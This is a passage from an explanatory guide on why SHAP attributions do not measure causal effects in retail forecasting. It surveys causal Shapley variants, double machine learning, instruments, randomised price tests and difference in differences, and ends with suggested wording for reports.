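Some researchers want to use SHAP instead of regression coefficients. Ragodos and colleagues cite Berger (2023), who calls a machine-learning model combined with SHAP an "alternative to OLS" (ordinary least squares, the standard linear regression). This approach appeals to researchers because they don't have to specify curved relationships and interactions in advance. Others add that machine-learning models handle many predictors better, or predict better.

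The argument is sound when it comes to the shape of a relationship. If a snack sells best at 20°C and equally badly on cold and hot days, a straight-line regression can give temperature a coefficient of zero. A dependence plot would show the peak. A regression would also find it, but only if the analyst thought to add a squared term.

The claim is much less accurate about the size of an effect. In the car-park example, an ordinary regression with plenty of data gives weather, events and paydays their true coefficients of 1 and gives cars a coefficient of 0, while the SHAP plots of the penalised model have a slope of 0.4 for all four.

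When demand is hidden, regression and SHAP fail in the same way. The earlier linear model learned an elasticity of −3 instead of −2, and −3 is both its regression coefficient and the slope of its SHAP plot. So Berger's argument that SHAP offers similar economic insights to a regression is not evidence that either is causal. A regression also comes with standard errors, while an analyst using SHAP has to retrain the model on resampled data to estimate a slope's uncertainty.

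### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Several variants of SHAP use a causal graph in the calculation. They are most useful when one feature affects another, such as when advertising brings visits to a website. In the earlier example, one more unit of advertising adds 3 sales directly and 2 visits, each of which adds 5 sales, so its total effect is 13 sales.

Frye and colleagues introduced asymmetric Shapley values, which add features to the calculation only in orders that put causes before their consequences. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, use them for cancer patients, whose genes affect the stage of the disease. Genes, stage and age have six possible orders, and the method averages over the three that put genes before stage. The genes then receive credit for the part of their effect that runs through the stage.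 Absent features take values from the conditional average, because van de Wiel and colleagues consider it inconsistent to respect the direction of a link but ignore the correlation it creates.

Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values still average over every order in which the features can join, but they change how the absent features are filled in. The calculation sets the present features by intervention and lets the effects spread along the causal graph's arrows. Setting advertising one unit higher also raises visits by 2, so the forecast rises by 13. Setting visits 2 higher leaves advertising unchanged, so the forecast rises by 10. With both set, it rises by 13. Advertising therefore adds 13 when it joins first and 3 when it joins last, an average of 8. Visits add 10 when they join first and nothing when they join last, an average of 5.

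For a week with one extra unit of advertising and the two extra visits it brings, the versions divide the 13 extra sales in four different ways:

| Version | Advertising | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 3 | 10 |
| Conditional SHAP | 7.25 | 5.75 |
| Causal Shapley values | 8 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 13 | 0 |

Even with a correct graph and a perfect model, causal Shapley values give advertising 8 sales, although its total effect is 13. The extra advertising would bring 13 sales, and the two visits would bring 10 if the company got them some other way. These effects total 23, but the shares must add up to 13, so the shares cannot all equal the effects. Asymmetric values give advertising the full 13, which leaves nothing for the visits.

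Researchers who accept the same causal graph still disagree about how to divide credit for a prediction. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that asymmetric Shapley values never credit a cause for what it adds after its consequence is already included. They also object that causal Shapley values can set a consequence to a value without including the cause that helped produce it. Their method assigns credit to the graph's arrows instead of the features. Its stated goal is to divide up individual predictions, not to estimate the population-level causal effects that a retailer needs when choosing an advertising budget.

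### Explaining the forecast or explaining sales

Even with a causal graph of the features, asymmetric and causal Shapley values normally explain the model's forecast rather than actual sales, so they reproduce the model's mistakes. For the hotel model without a trade-fair column, they still give price a value of −6 at €100 and +6 at €150, because the model forecasts more rooms at the higher price.

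do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues proposed, can explain either the model or the outcome itself. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, define the value of a set of features S as

v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)],

where s stands for the features' actual values in the row and Y is whatever the analyst wants to explain. If Y is the forecast, the calculation shows how the model would respond to an intervention. If Y is actual sales, it estimates how the market would respond.

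This choice changes the result in the car park example. Suppose five members of staff park their cars there on an otherwise average day. The penalised model gives each car a weight of 0.4, so its forecast rises by 2 units. Causal Shapley values assign those 2 units to the cars, because the car count changes the forecast. The do-Shapley values for sales assign the cars zero, because no arrow leads from cars to sales. Parafita and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are zero for every feature that is not a direct or indirect cause of the outcome.

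Explaining sales requires stronger assumptions. The analyst needs the full causal graph and must be able to compute every v(S) from the graph and the data. If the hotel manager's graph includes trade fairs as a hidden cause of both price and sales, the data cannot determine E[sales | do(price)], and the calculation has to stop. Having no chart is less satisfying, but it is better than relying on the upward-sloping one.

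Calculating do-Shapley values also takes a lot of computation. Earlier methods needed a separate formula, and models to estimate its terms, for each of up to 2^M sets of M features. Parafita and colleagues train one model of the whole causal system and simulate the interventions in it. In their tests on simulated data, models that matched the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values.

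The values add up to expected sales under the row's settings minus average sales, so they leave out the effect of chance on that week's actual sales. Parafita and colleagues show that this effect can be counted as the noise's own contribution if the noise adds to sales and sales have no hidden confounders.

### Credit for a check that never happened

We may know the effects of interventions and still not know what caused a particular outcome. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that rejects every woman and checks credit scores only for men. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Her credit played no role because the bank never checked it, but SHAP splits responsibility roughly evenly between her gender and her credit.

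They write that causal SHAP is an improvement but still conflicts with the causal structure in some cases. A simple version of the bank example shows how. Suppose half of the applicants are men, half have good credit, and the two are unrelated. The model approves only men with good credit, so the average approval rate is 25%. Setting gender to female lowers the rate to zero, and so does setting credit to bad. For a woman with bad credit, causal Shapley values therefore assign −12.5 percentage points to each feature. Credit receives half of the reduction because the model uses it for men.

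Similarly, if a shop was out of a product in a week without advertising, the lack of advertising can get a negative value, even though advertising could not have increased sales that week. Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score that keeps some of the actual circumstances fixed, such as the missing credit check, while varying the possible causes. It needs a trained causal model that can simulate alternative outcomes, which is considerably more than a forecasting model provides.

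### Dividing the effect of a plan

In *CAS*, Georgiades and Varnava (2026) introduced the Causal Attribution Score, which starts from actions instead of features. The analyst lists the possible actions and gives each a baseline and a target, such as no display (baseline) and a display (target). The Shapley formula then divides the effect of carrying out all the actions together among them.

Suppose a promotion alone adds 30 units, a display alone adds 10, and both together add 60. The promotion gets (30 + 50) / 2 = 40 units and the display gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20. The score converts these into shares of the total, 67% and 33%. The shares do not show the size of the effect, since 4 and 2 units would give the same scores. They also do not show what the shop would lose by dropping one action, which for the display is 30 units, not 20. Georgiades and Varnava say that the score is for explanation,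 not optimisation, and that anyone choosing an action should keep the original effects.

The score depends on assumptions that its formula cannot test. For a shop, they amount to the following:

- The actions are well defined. "A 10% price cut for one week" qualifies, but "lower prices" mixes temporary and lasting cuts.
- When the shop carries out an action, the recorded sales are the sales that this action produces.
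- Among weeks with the same recorded features, those with and without the action are otherwise comparable, so there is no hidden confounding.
- Every combination of actions has a real chance of occurring in every kind of week.
- The analyst specifies whether an action for one product can affect the sales of another.

In simulations with three actions and known effects, the score's average error was 0.107, compared with 0.173 when Georgiades and Varnava estimated each action separately. The advantage disappeared when the actions did not interact. Both methods found the most important action about equally often, 80% and 78% of the time.

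They also compared ordinary SHAP with a related score that ranks features by how much they explain differences in an estimated effect. In an experiment that offered unemployed people in Pennsylvania a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting the length of unemployment and 2nd for explaining differences in the bonus's effect. A weak predictor of how quickly people find work may therefore be more useful for predicting who responds to the bonus. But the estimated effect for the same person varied widely over five reruns, with a mean of −0.155 and a standard deviation of 0.120, so the exact ranks are not very reliable.

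### When the graph is wrong

Suppose an analyst reverses one arrow in the advertising example, believing that the company advertises more when visits rise. For the same week, the 13 extra sales now divide as follows:

| Version | Advertising, correct graph | Advertising, reversed arrow | Visits, correct graph | Visits, reversed arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | 8 | 2.25 | 5 | 10.75 |
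| Asymmetric Shapley values | 13 | 1.5 | 0 | 11.5 |

The forecasts are identical and the values still add up to 13, so neither the test error nor the additivity check reveals the mistake. If advertising and visits follow normal distributions, both graphs fit the data equally well. Choosing the right graph requires knowing whether the company sets its advertising budget before or after it sees the visits.

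A missing confounder is just as damaging. If the manager's graph leaves out the trade fairs, the do-Shapley calculation no longer stops. It treats the average sales of 64 rooms at €100 and 76 rooms at €150 as the effects of those prices, and so predicts that the hotel would sell 12 more rooms a night at the higher price, when it would actually sell 20 fewer. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the graph and does not guarantee that a good model of one part will make up for a bad model of another.

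*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* suggests trusting causal attributions when different estimation methods largely agree and questioning them when the methods disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because methods that use the same graph and records can all miss the same influence on sales, such as a trade fair.

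## How to estimate what changes sales, and where SHAP helps

Even when SHAP uses a causal graph, it divides one outcome among many features. A retailer that needs the effect of a single price or promotion can estimate it directly. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how they handle influences on sales that are missing from the data.

### Double machine learning

Double machine learning estimates the effect of one feature and uses prediction models only to remove the influence of the others. In its simplest form, as Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, it assumes that

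sales = θ × price + g(controls) + noise,

where θ is the effect of one extra euro, the controls are the features that may influence both price and sales, and g can be any function of them. The analyst then takes four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the price from the controls.
2. Train a second model to predict sales from the same controls, leaving out the price.
3. Subtract both predictions from the actual values. The remainders are called residuals.
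4. Estimate θ as the slope of a straight line through the residuals: θ = Σ (price residual × sales residual) / Σ (price residual)².

Suppose the hotel has added a column for trade fairs. The average price is €105 on ordinary nights and €145 on fair nights, and the hotel sells an average of 58 and 82 rooms. Subtracting these averages gives:

| Kind of night | Price | Share of nights | Price residual | Rooms residual |
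|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | €100 | 45% | −5 | +2 |
| Ordinary | €150 | 5% | +45 | −18 |
| Trade fair | €100 | 5% | −45 | +18 |
| Trade fair | €150 | 45% | +5 | −2 |

All four points lie on a line with a slope of −0.4 rooms per euro, so the method correctly estimates that the hotel sells 20 fewer rooms at €150 than at €100. The two rare kinds of night make up 10% of the data but contribute 90% of the sum in the denominator. The estimate therefore depends mostly on nights when the manager set an unusual price. If the manager had never done so, every price residual would be zero and the slope could not be estimated.

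Using two models makes the estimate less sensitive to their errors. Suppose a penalty on complexity makes both models learn only 90% of the difference between fair and ordinary nights. The estimated price effect is then −19.1 rooms instead of −20. A simpler method would estimate how many rooms a fair adds at a given price, subtract those rooms from sales, and relate the remainder to the price itself. With the same 10% error, estimating 36 rooms instead of the true 40, it would give a price effect of −16.8 rooms. In double machine learning, the models' errors enter the estimate only multiplied together or squared, so small errors barely change it.

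A model can also memorise its training rows, which leaves residuals too close to zero to be useful for comparison. Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts, trains both models on four of them and calculates the residuals for the fifth, then repeats this for each of the other parts. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) explains that working with both sets of residuals counters the bias from penalties, while cross-fitting counters the bias from overfitting.

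The result still depends on the analyst's choices. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed data from an online job market to estimate how a task's pay affects the time it takes to fill, with the task descriptions as controls. Reasonable prediction algorithms gave estimates different enough to change the economic conclusion. The random split also adds some variation. An analyst should try several algorithms and splits and report the range.

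None of this helps with a confounder that is missing from the table. Without the trade-fair column, the models can only predict the overall averages of €125 and 70 rooms. The residuals then give a slope of +0.24 rooms per euro, or 12 more rooms at €150 than at €100, which is the same wrong answer as the SHAP plot.

### One success and one failure in the same simulation

Dillon and colleagues tried the method on their simulated subscription business. In that simulation, SHAP had shown an effect for advertising, which had none, and the wrong sign for the effect of discounts.

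For ad spend, they used the other seven features as controls. These include monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, the only two variables that influence ad spend in the simulation. The p-value was 0.85, which means that if ad spend had no effect, 85% of such estimates would be at least this far from zero by chance. The researchers correctly concluded they had no evidence of an effect.

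However, a high P-value can also come from an imprecise estimate. In the simulation's code, usage and upgrades determine ad spend except for a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, so the data contain little independent variation in ad spend. A company in this position should look at the confidence interval, which shows how large an effect the data can rule out.

For discount, the same procedure estimated a large negative effect. The estimate is wrong because the controls don't include the hidden confounder, product need. Nothing in the output shows that this estimate is worse than the first.

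If the causal graph is unknown, the article suggests using the redundancy clustering in the SHAP bar chart to find candidate controls. For ad spend, the clustering identifies usage and upgrades. But it also groups sales calls with customer interactions, a mediator that does not belong among the controls. The article says that when in doubt, controlling for a feature is generally safer than leaving it out. For sales data, that advice should exclude columns such as returns and closing stock, which record the consequences of sales.

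### A sign that changed at Lowe's

A study at the American home-improvement chain Lowe's shows how hard it is to judge such an estimate on real data. In *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, Gupta and Surendran (2025) used company data on product lines from 2019 to 2024. They cut 64 columns to seven by repeatedly deleting any that had a correlation above 0.3 with another. The seven are seasonality, underperforming products, inventory, out-of-stock items, negative customer perception, lack of seller responsiveness and stock market trends.

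They trained three models. On validation data, the average absolute error was 13.5% of average sales for XGBoost, 23.4% for a random forest and 23.6% for an explainable boosting model, which is built so that people can read its parts. In the SHAP ranking, which they took from the explainable model, seller unresponsiveness came first, followed by negative customer perception and underperforming products. Some of the dependence plots looked odd. For example, sales forecasts rose slightly as customer perception got worse.

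Gupta and Surendran then used double machine learning to estimate how seller unresponsiveness affects sales. When they controlled only for customer perception, unresponsiveness seemed to increase sales. The estimated effect became negative after they added underperforming products and out-of-stock items as controls. They call the negative sign correct because they expected unresponsiveness to reduce sales.

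The change of sign shows that the estimate depends heavily on the controls, and a third set of controls might have changed the sign again. The change is weak evidence that the second estimate is right, because only the researchers' expectation supports that estimate. If the true effect were zero and each set of controls produced a random sign, an analyst who tried two sets would get at least one negative estimate 75% of the time.

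The choice of columns is also doubtful, because deleting correlated features can remove confounders that the method needs to control for. If slow sellers fail to restock, out-of-stock items might be a mediator, and controlling for them would hide part of the harm that slow responses do to sales. Gupta and Surendran could have made a stronger case by choosing the controls in advance from a causal graph, or by randomly assigning some sellers to a programme to improve their response times.

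### Instruments

Analysts can use an instrument to estimate the effect of price on sales even when demand is hidden. An instrument is a variable that shifts the price, is unrelated to hidden demand, and affects sales only through the price. Wholesale cost is a common candidate. If a poor harvest makes coffee beans more expensive, shops raise the price of coffee for a reason unrelated to how many people want coffee that week.

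Take the earlier linear example, in which the true elasticity is −2 but a forecasting model learns −3 because the shop discounts in busy weeks. Suppose that wholesale cost is the only other reason for price changes. A 1% rise in cost then raises the price by 1% and lowers sales by 2%, on average. The instrument's effect on sales divided by its effect on price gives the elasticity:

Cov(log sales, log cost) / Cov(log price, log cost) = −0.02 / 0.01 = −2.

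Companies can also create instruments. Dillon and colleagues suggest emailing a random group of customers to encourage them to try a new product feature. If the email raises the share who try it by 10 percentage points and the renewal rate by 2 points, trying the feature raises renewal by 2/10, or 20 percentage points. This estimate applies to customers who tried the feature because of the email, who may differ from the rest.

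Good instruments are hard to find in ordinary sales data. A manufacturer may lower the wholesale price in the same week that it runs television ads, so the wholesale price is related to demand. In the Midwestern grocery experiment, Bray and colleagues tested the usual candidates against random prices: the chain's prices in other stores, earlier prices, raw-material prices and wholesale prices. All except wholesale prices gave average elasticities below −1, compared with −0.34 in the experiment, and none convincingly closed the gap. The researchers also warn that published estimates may leave out results like theirs. Standard theory predicts elasticities below −1 for a profitable retailer, so someone who found a valid instrument and got −0.34 might have assumed it was a mistake and never published it.

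### What instruments do for forecasting models

Hong and colleagues compared forecasting models with a version of double machine learning that uses instruments. They tested LightGBM and several foundation models, which are already trained on many other datasets and forecast from the examples they are given. TabPFN, TabICLv2 and TabFM work on tables, Chronos-2 works on time series, and CCPFN was trained specifically to estimate causal effects.

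The first experiment used real sales of crackers and breakfast cereals at Dominick's. Nobody knows the true price effects there, so the researchers checked only the direction, counting how often each model predicted lower sales after a 10% price increase.

| Model | Crackers: forecast error | Crackers: right direction | Cereals: forecast error | Cereals: right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.368 | 83.4% | 0.499 | 94.2% |
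| TabPFN | 0.383 | 84.4% | 0.380 | 78.8% |
| TabICLv2 | 0.437 | 85.2% | 0.413 | 89.2% |
| TabFM | 0.484 | 84.4% | 0.494 | 86.9% |
| LightGBM | 0.389 | 91.5% | 0.367 | 83.8% |
| Double machine learning | 0.463 | 100% | 0.442 | 100% |

For crackers, Chronos-2 had the most accurate forecasts but was the worst at predicting that sales fall after a price increase. For cereals, its forecasts were the least accurate, but it got the direction right more often than any other model without instruments. A retailer that chose the most accurate forecaster in each category would get a model that predicts unchanged or higher sales after a price increase in about one case in six.

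The perfect score for double machine learning is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method estimates one set of price effects for all products in a category. A single correct sign therefore makes practically every row correct. The score also doesn't measure whether the size of the effect is correct.

The second experiment used simulated sales of 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores, where the true effects are known. The researchers measured how far each model's predicted sales response to a 10% price change was from the true response. They gave the models from 100 store-weeks of data (a store-week is one store in one week) up to 102,340 for the models that could handle that many. When discounts followed hidden demand, more data generally improved the forecasts, but the error in the price response stayed flat or grew for models without instruments. When discounts did not follow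 demand, more data generally reduced both the forecast error and the price-response error.

The third experiment gave the models two valid instruments, the product's cost and a random number that set the depth of each promotion's discount. Some runs included them as ordinary extra columns. Others included only residuals, the part of the price that the instruments and other controls do not explain. The table shows the results with hidden demand:

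| Model | Forecast error: no instruments | Residuals | Raw instruments | Price-response error: no instruments | Residuals | Raw instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.306 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.153 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.409 | 0.381 | 0.354 | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.179 |
| TabPFN | 0.353 | 0.325 | 0.329 | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.193 |
| TabFM | 0.411 | 0.365 | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.123 |
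| CCPFN | 0.415 | 0.389 | 0.407 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.128 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.358 | 0.344 | 0.393 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.088 |

Double machine learning, which uses the instruments directly, had a forecast error of 0.362 and a price-response error of 0.046. Predicting no response would give a price-response error of 0.144. Even using the true demand would give an error of 0.042, because prices are rounded.

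Residuals clearly helped LightGBM, TabICLv2 and TabPFN, and made little difference to the other three. Raw instruments made every model's price response worse, and three models did worse than predicting no response. Yet every model except Chronos-2 forecast better with raw instruments than with no instruments, so an analyst who judged the instruments by forecast error would keep them.

The linear example shows why the form matters. There, the part of the log price that cost does not explain is −0.5 × hidden demand. A model that gets this residual learns

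log sales = −2 × log price − 2 × residual.

A model that gets the raw cost instead learns

log sales = −4 × log price + 2 × log cost.

The residual is log price minus log cost, so the two equations make the same forecast for every past week, but they give different predictions for a price cut. With the residual, and therefore hidden demand, held fixed, the first equation predicts that a 10% cut raises sales by 23%, which is correct. With cost held fixed, the second predicts 52%. This is too high because, in the past, a low price without a low cost meant that the shop expected a busy week, and the prediction includes that extra demand.

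The simulation favors double machine learning. The instruments are valid by construction, and the method handles regular prices and discounts separately on a logarithmic scale, similar to how the simulated customers respond to them. The other models get only the price paid and a promotion flag. On real data, where the instruments may not be valid and the demand curves are unknown, the advantage of double machine learning could be much smaller.

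### Randomised price tests

In a randomised test, the retailer sets prices by chance, so the prices cannot follow hidden demand. The grocery chain that worked with Bray and colleagues multiplied each product's previous price in each store by a random number, usually between 0.8 and 1.2. The researchers checked that these numbers were unrelated to earlier sales. They used the assigned prices as an instrument for the prices customers actually paid, to allow for stores that didn't follow the plan exactly.

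A test needs enough stores to detect the effect. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to the test, the percentage change in sales varies across stores with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 50 stores at a 10% higher price and 50 at the usual price, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/50) = 2 points, so the 95% interval extends about 4 points either way. That is precise enough to detect the effect if the elasticity is −2, because sales would fall by 17%. If it is −0.3, sales would fall by only 3%, and an interval around that estimate would include zero. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many stores. The retailer also has to charge some customers prices it does not believe are best for the whole test.

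Stores do not always carry out the plan. In the Dominick's experiments of the early 1990s, 10% changes in regular prices moved volume by only about 3% over 16 weeks, as Iyer recounts, but the actual price changes may have been smaller. Abrams, Gui and Hortaçsu (2017), in *Finding Exogenous Variation in Data*, compared the published price changes with the store records:

| Category, stores assigned higher prices | Published change | Change in the records |
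|---|---|---|
| Cereals | +10% | +4.0% |
| Toothpaste | +7% | +3.8% |
| Frozen entrees | +11% | +0.1% |
| Canned soups | +14% | −0.1% |

The comparison is rough because the surviving documents do not list the products in the test. But if prices really moved by 4% instead of 10%, a 3% change in volume would mean an elasticity of about −0.75.

Abrams and colleagues also estimated elasticities of between −1.2 and −5.0 from the test periods, depending on the category. These estimates are not purely experimental either, because the regression controls for differences between products, between stores and between the two periods, but not for changes in a single product over time. If the whole chain promoted one toothpaste during the test period, the promotion would be counted as part of the price variation. We therefore cannot tell from the Dominick's records whether customers respond weakly to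 regular prices.

A test can also be too short to measure a lasting effect. In *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, Xu (2026) randomly assigned price levels to more than 800 vending machines for three to six months. The number of customers fell immediately after a price increase and then recovered, so a two-week test would have overstated the lasting loss. A short test of a temporary price cut can also overstate its effect if customers stockpile.

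Spillovers cause a different error. If a price cut draws 30 customers from a neighbouring store used as the comparison, one store gains 30 and the other loses 30. The test then shows a difference of 60, although the chain has gained no customers. Retailers can reduce this error by assigning prices to whole towns instead of single stores, but this leaves fewer units to compare. They should also add up sales across the product category, because a discounted brand may take its extra sales from other brands in the store.

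The results of even a large test can be disputed. In his evaluation of the Bray and colleagues experiment, Roemheld asked whether staff always put the assigned prices on the shelves, whether shoppers noticed the unadvertised price changes, and whether price cuts caused stockouts that hid part of the demand. A retailer can check the first and third by recording shelf prices and stockouts during the test.

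### Difference in differences

When a retailer cannot randomise, it can compare the change in a place where it acted with the change in a similar place where it did not:

effect = (after − before, where it acted) − (after − before, where it did not).

eBay used this approach to measure the value of ads that appear when someone searches for the name eBay. It stopped buying them on Microsoft's search engine, MSN. According to Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"*, clicks from MSN to eBay were then 5.6% lower. But the season had changed as well. eBay was still buying the ads on Google, so the researchers used clicks from Google to estimate what would have happened anyway. After this correction, the loss was only about 0.5%. People who searched for eBay and saw no ad simply clicked on the ordinary search result below.

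Blake and colleagues ran regional tests of ads for other search terms and found that the ads brought in new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on ads shown to frequent customers who would have bought anyway, and the average return was negative. A forecasting model would probably have ranked ad clicks highly, because people click on ads when they are about to buy.

The method assumes that sales in both places would have changed by the same amount without the action. If a rival had opened near the test stores in the same month, the estimated effect of the price change would include the rival's effect. Analysts can test the method on dates when no action was taken, where it should find no effect. Iyer's comparison of Dominick's stores failed this test.

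Some retailers' records already contain useful price variation. Gupta and Kamble consider stores that have each charged at least two prices, set independently of short-term changes in demand, for instance because head office fixed the price calendar in advance. Comparing two prices within a store removes any lasting difference between stores, but with so few observations the estimated slope is very noisy. Their method therefore trains a model on many stores. For each store, the model receives all the prices and the sales at all but two of them, and is trained to predict the sales at one of those two, chosen at random. Because the model has no information about which of the two was chosen, it has to learn the store's whole response to price. In simulations with strong confounding, the method estimated the true price effects better than standard methods, and on real retail data it predicted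 sales better at prices withheld from training.

### How well records reproduce advertising experiments

The largest test of whether careful statistics can replace an experiment comes from advertising. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) explains two reasons for doubt. Firms spend more where and when they expect high demand, and they tend to raise spending on different media at the same time, which makes the effects of each channel hard to separate.

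Gordon and Moakler (2022), in *Close Enough?*, took 663 randomised ad experiments at Facebook and tried to reproduce the results from ordinary user records, with more than 5,000 features per user. They used double machine learning and a form of matching, which compares people who saw an ad with people who were about equally likely to see it but did not. The table shows the median lift, meaning the percentage by which ads increased each outcome:

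| Outcome | Experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching but still overstated the typical effect by a factor of three to five. Facebook's system chooses who sees an ad partly by predicting who will respond. Adjusting for thousands of features did not remove the bias this creates, and few retailers have data that detailed.

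Estimates from observational data are not always so inaccurate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, cites a comparison of medical studies from 1985 to 1998 in which observational and randomised results largely agreed. It contrasts this with an earlier study of online advertising, where observational methods often missed the experimental results despite extensive data on the users. The size of the error seems to depend on how people or systems choose who gets the treatment. They set prices and target ads largely according to expected sales, which is about the worst case for estimating effects from observational data.

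A retailer with a large advertising budget should therefore run at least a few experiments and use them to check its other estimates. If double machine learning reproduces the effects measured in those experiments, the retailer has some reason to trust it for similar, untested campaigns.

### Where SHAP helps

SHAP is good for finding mistakes in a model. If closing stock has by far the longest bar, the model is using a number that nobody will have when making a real forecast. This leak makes test results look excellent but ruins forecasts in use. The dependence plot can also expose data errors. If one dot is at €199 and all other prices are near €2, that price is probably missing a decimal point. A sudden step in the dots for opening stock may mean that a supplier switched from counting bottles to counting crates.

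Planners can use SHAP values to check a single forecast. If a promotion has a large SHAP value in next week's forecast, a planner who knows that the supplier has cancelled it can see that the forecast is out of date. The planner should then rerun the model without the promotion. Subtracting its SHAP value instead could leave the shop with too much stock, as it would in the three-feature model's promoted holiday week.

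The charts can also help the retailer choose what to test. A feature deserves a test if the retailer can change it, the result would alter a decision, and the possible gain exceeds the cost of the test. A long bar is one reason to suspect a large effect. In the subscription business, testing the two top-ranked features, discount and ad spend, would have shown that the model was misleading about both. A feature can deserve a test even if its bar is short, especially a price that has hardly moved in years.

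Finally, SHAP can describe how estimated effects vary between stores or customers. The analyst estimates an effect for each store, ideally from an experiment, and trains a model to predict that effect from the store's characteristics. SHAP then explains the predicted effect instead of predicted sales. Suppose the average price elasticity is −2.0 and the model predicts −2.6 for one store. SHAP might attribute −0.5 to a nearby competitor, −0.2 to young customers and +0.1 to the store's size. The retailer could use this breakdown to decide where to avoid price increases. The breakdown would not show that customers would become less price-sensitive if the competitor closed, because competitors may choose neighbourhoods where people already compare prices.

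Estimates for single stores are often noisy, and SHAP adds no measure of their uncertainty. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* describes an alternative that shows how an effect varies with one characteristic at a time, such as distance to the nearest competitor. The method uses double machine learning to remove the influence of the other variables, then draws a smooth curve of the effect against that characteristic. An analyst can put a confidence band around the curve, which makes it easier to see whether the effect really differs between stores.

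### Wording for a report

A report should name the model when it describes SHAP values and state the assumptions when it describes an effect. For the three-feature model, the text under the charts could read:

Promotion moves the model's weekly forecasts by 25.5 units on average, more than price (15) or holidays (3.2). These figures describe how the model forecasts sales under our past pricing, but they do not measure how many units a promotion adds, because we may have run promotions in weeks that would have been busy anyway. We recommend a randomised test before changing the promotion budget.

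An estimate from double machine learning needs its main condition in the same sentence:

> If trade fairs are the only thing that influenced both our prices and our bookings, charging €150 instead of €100 reduces our bookings by about 20 rooms a night.

After a randomised test, the report can make a causal claim, limited to what the test covered:

> In a 16-week test with 100 stores, a 10% higher price reduced unit sales by 3% (95% interval: a fall of 7% to a rise of 1%). The test does not show how customers would respond to a larger increase or over a longer period.

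Words such as "drives", "impact" and "lever" are best left out of the text around a SHAP chart, because most readers will take them as causal even if there is a footnote to the contrary.
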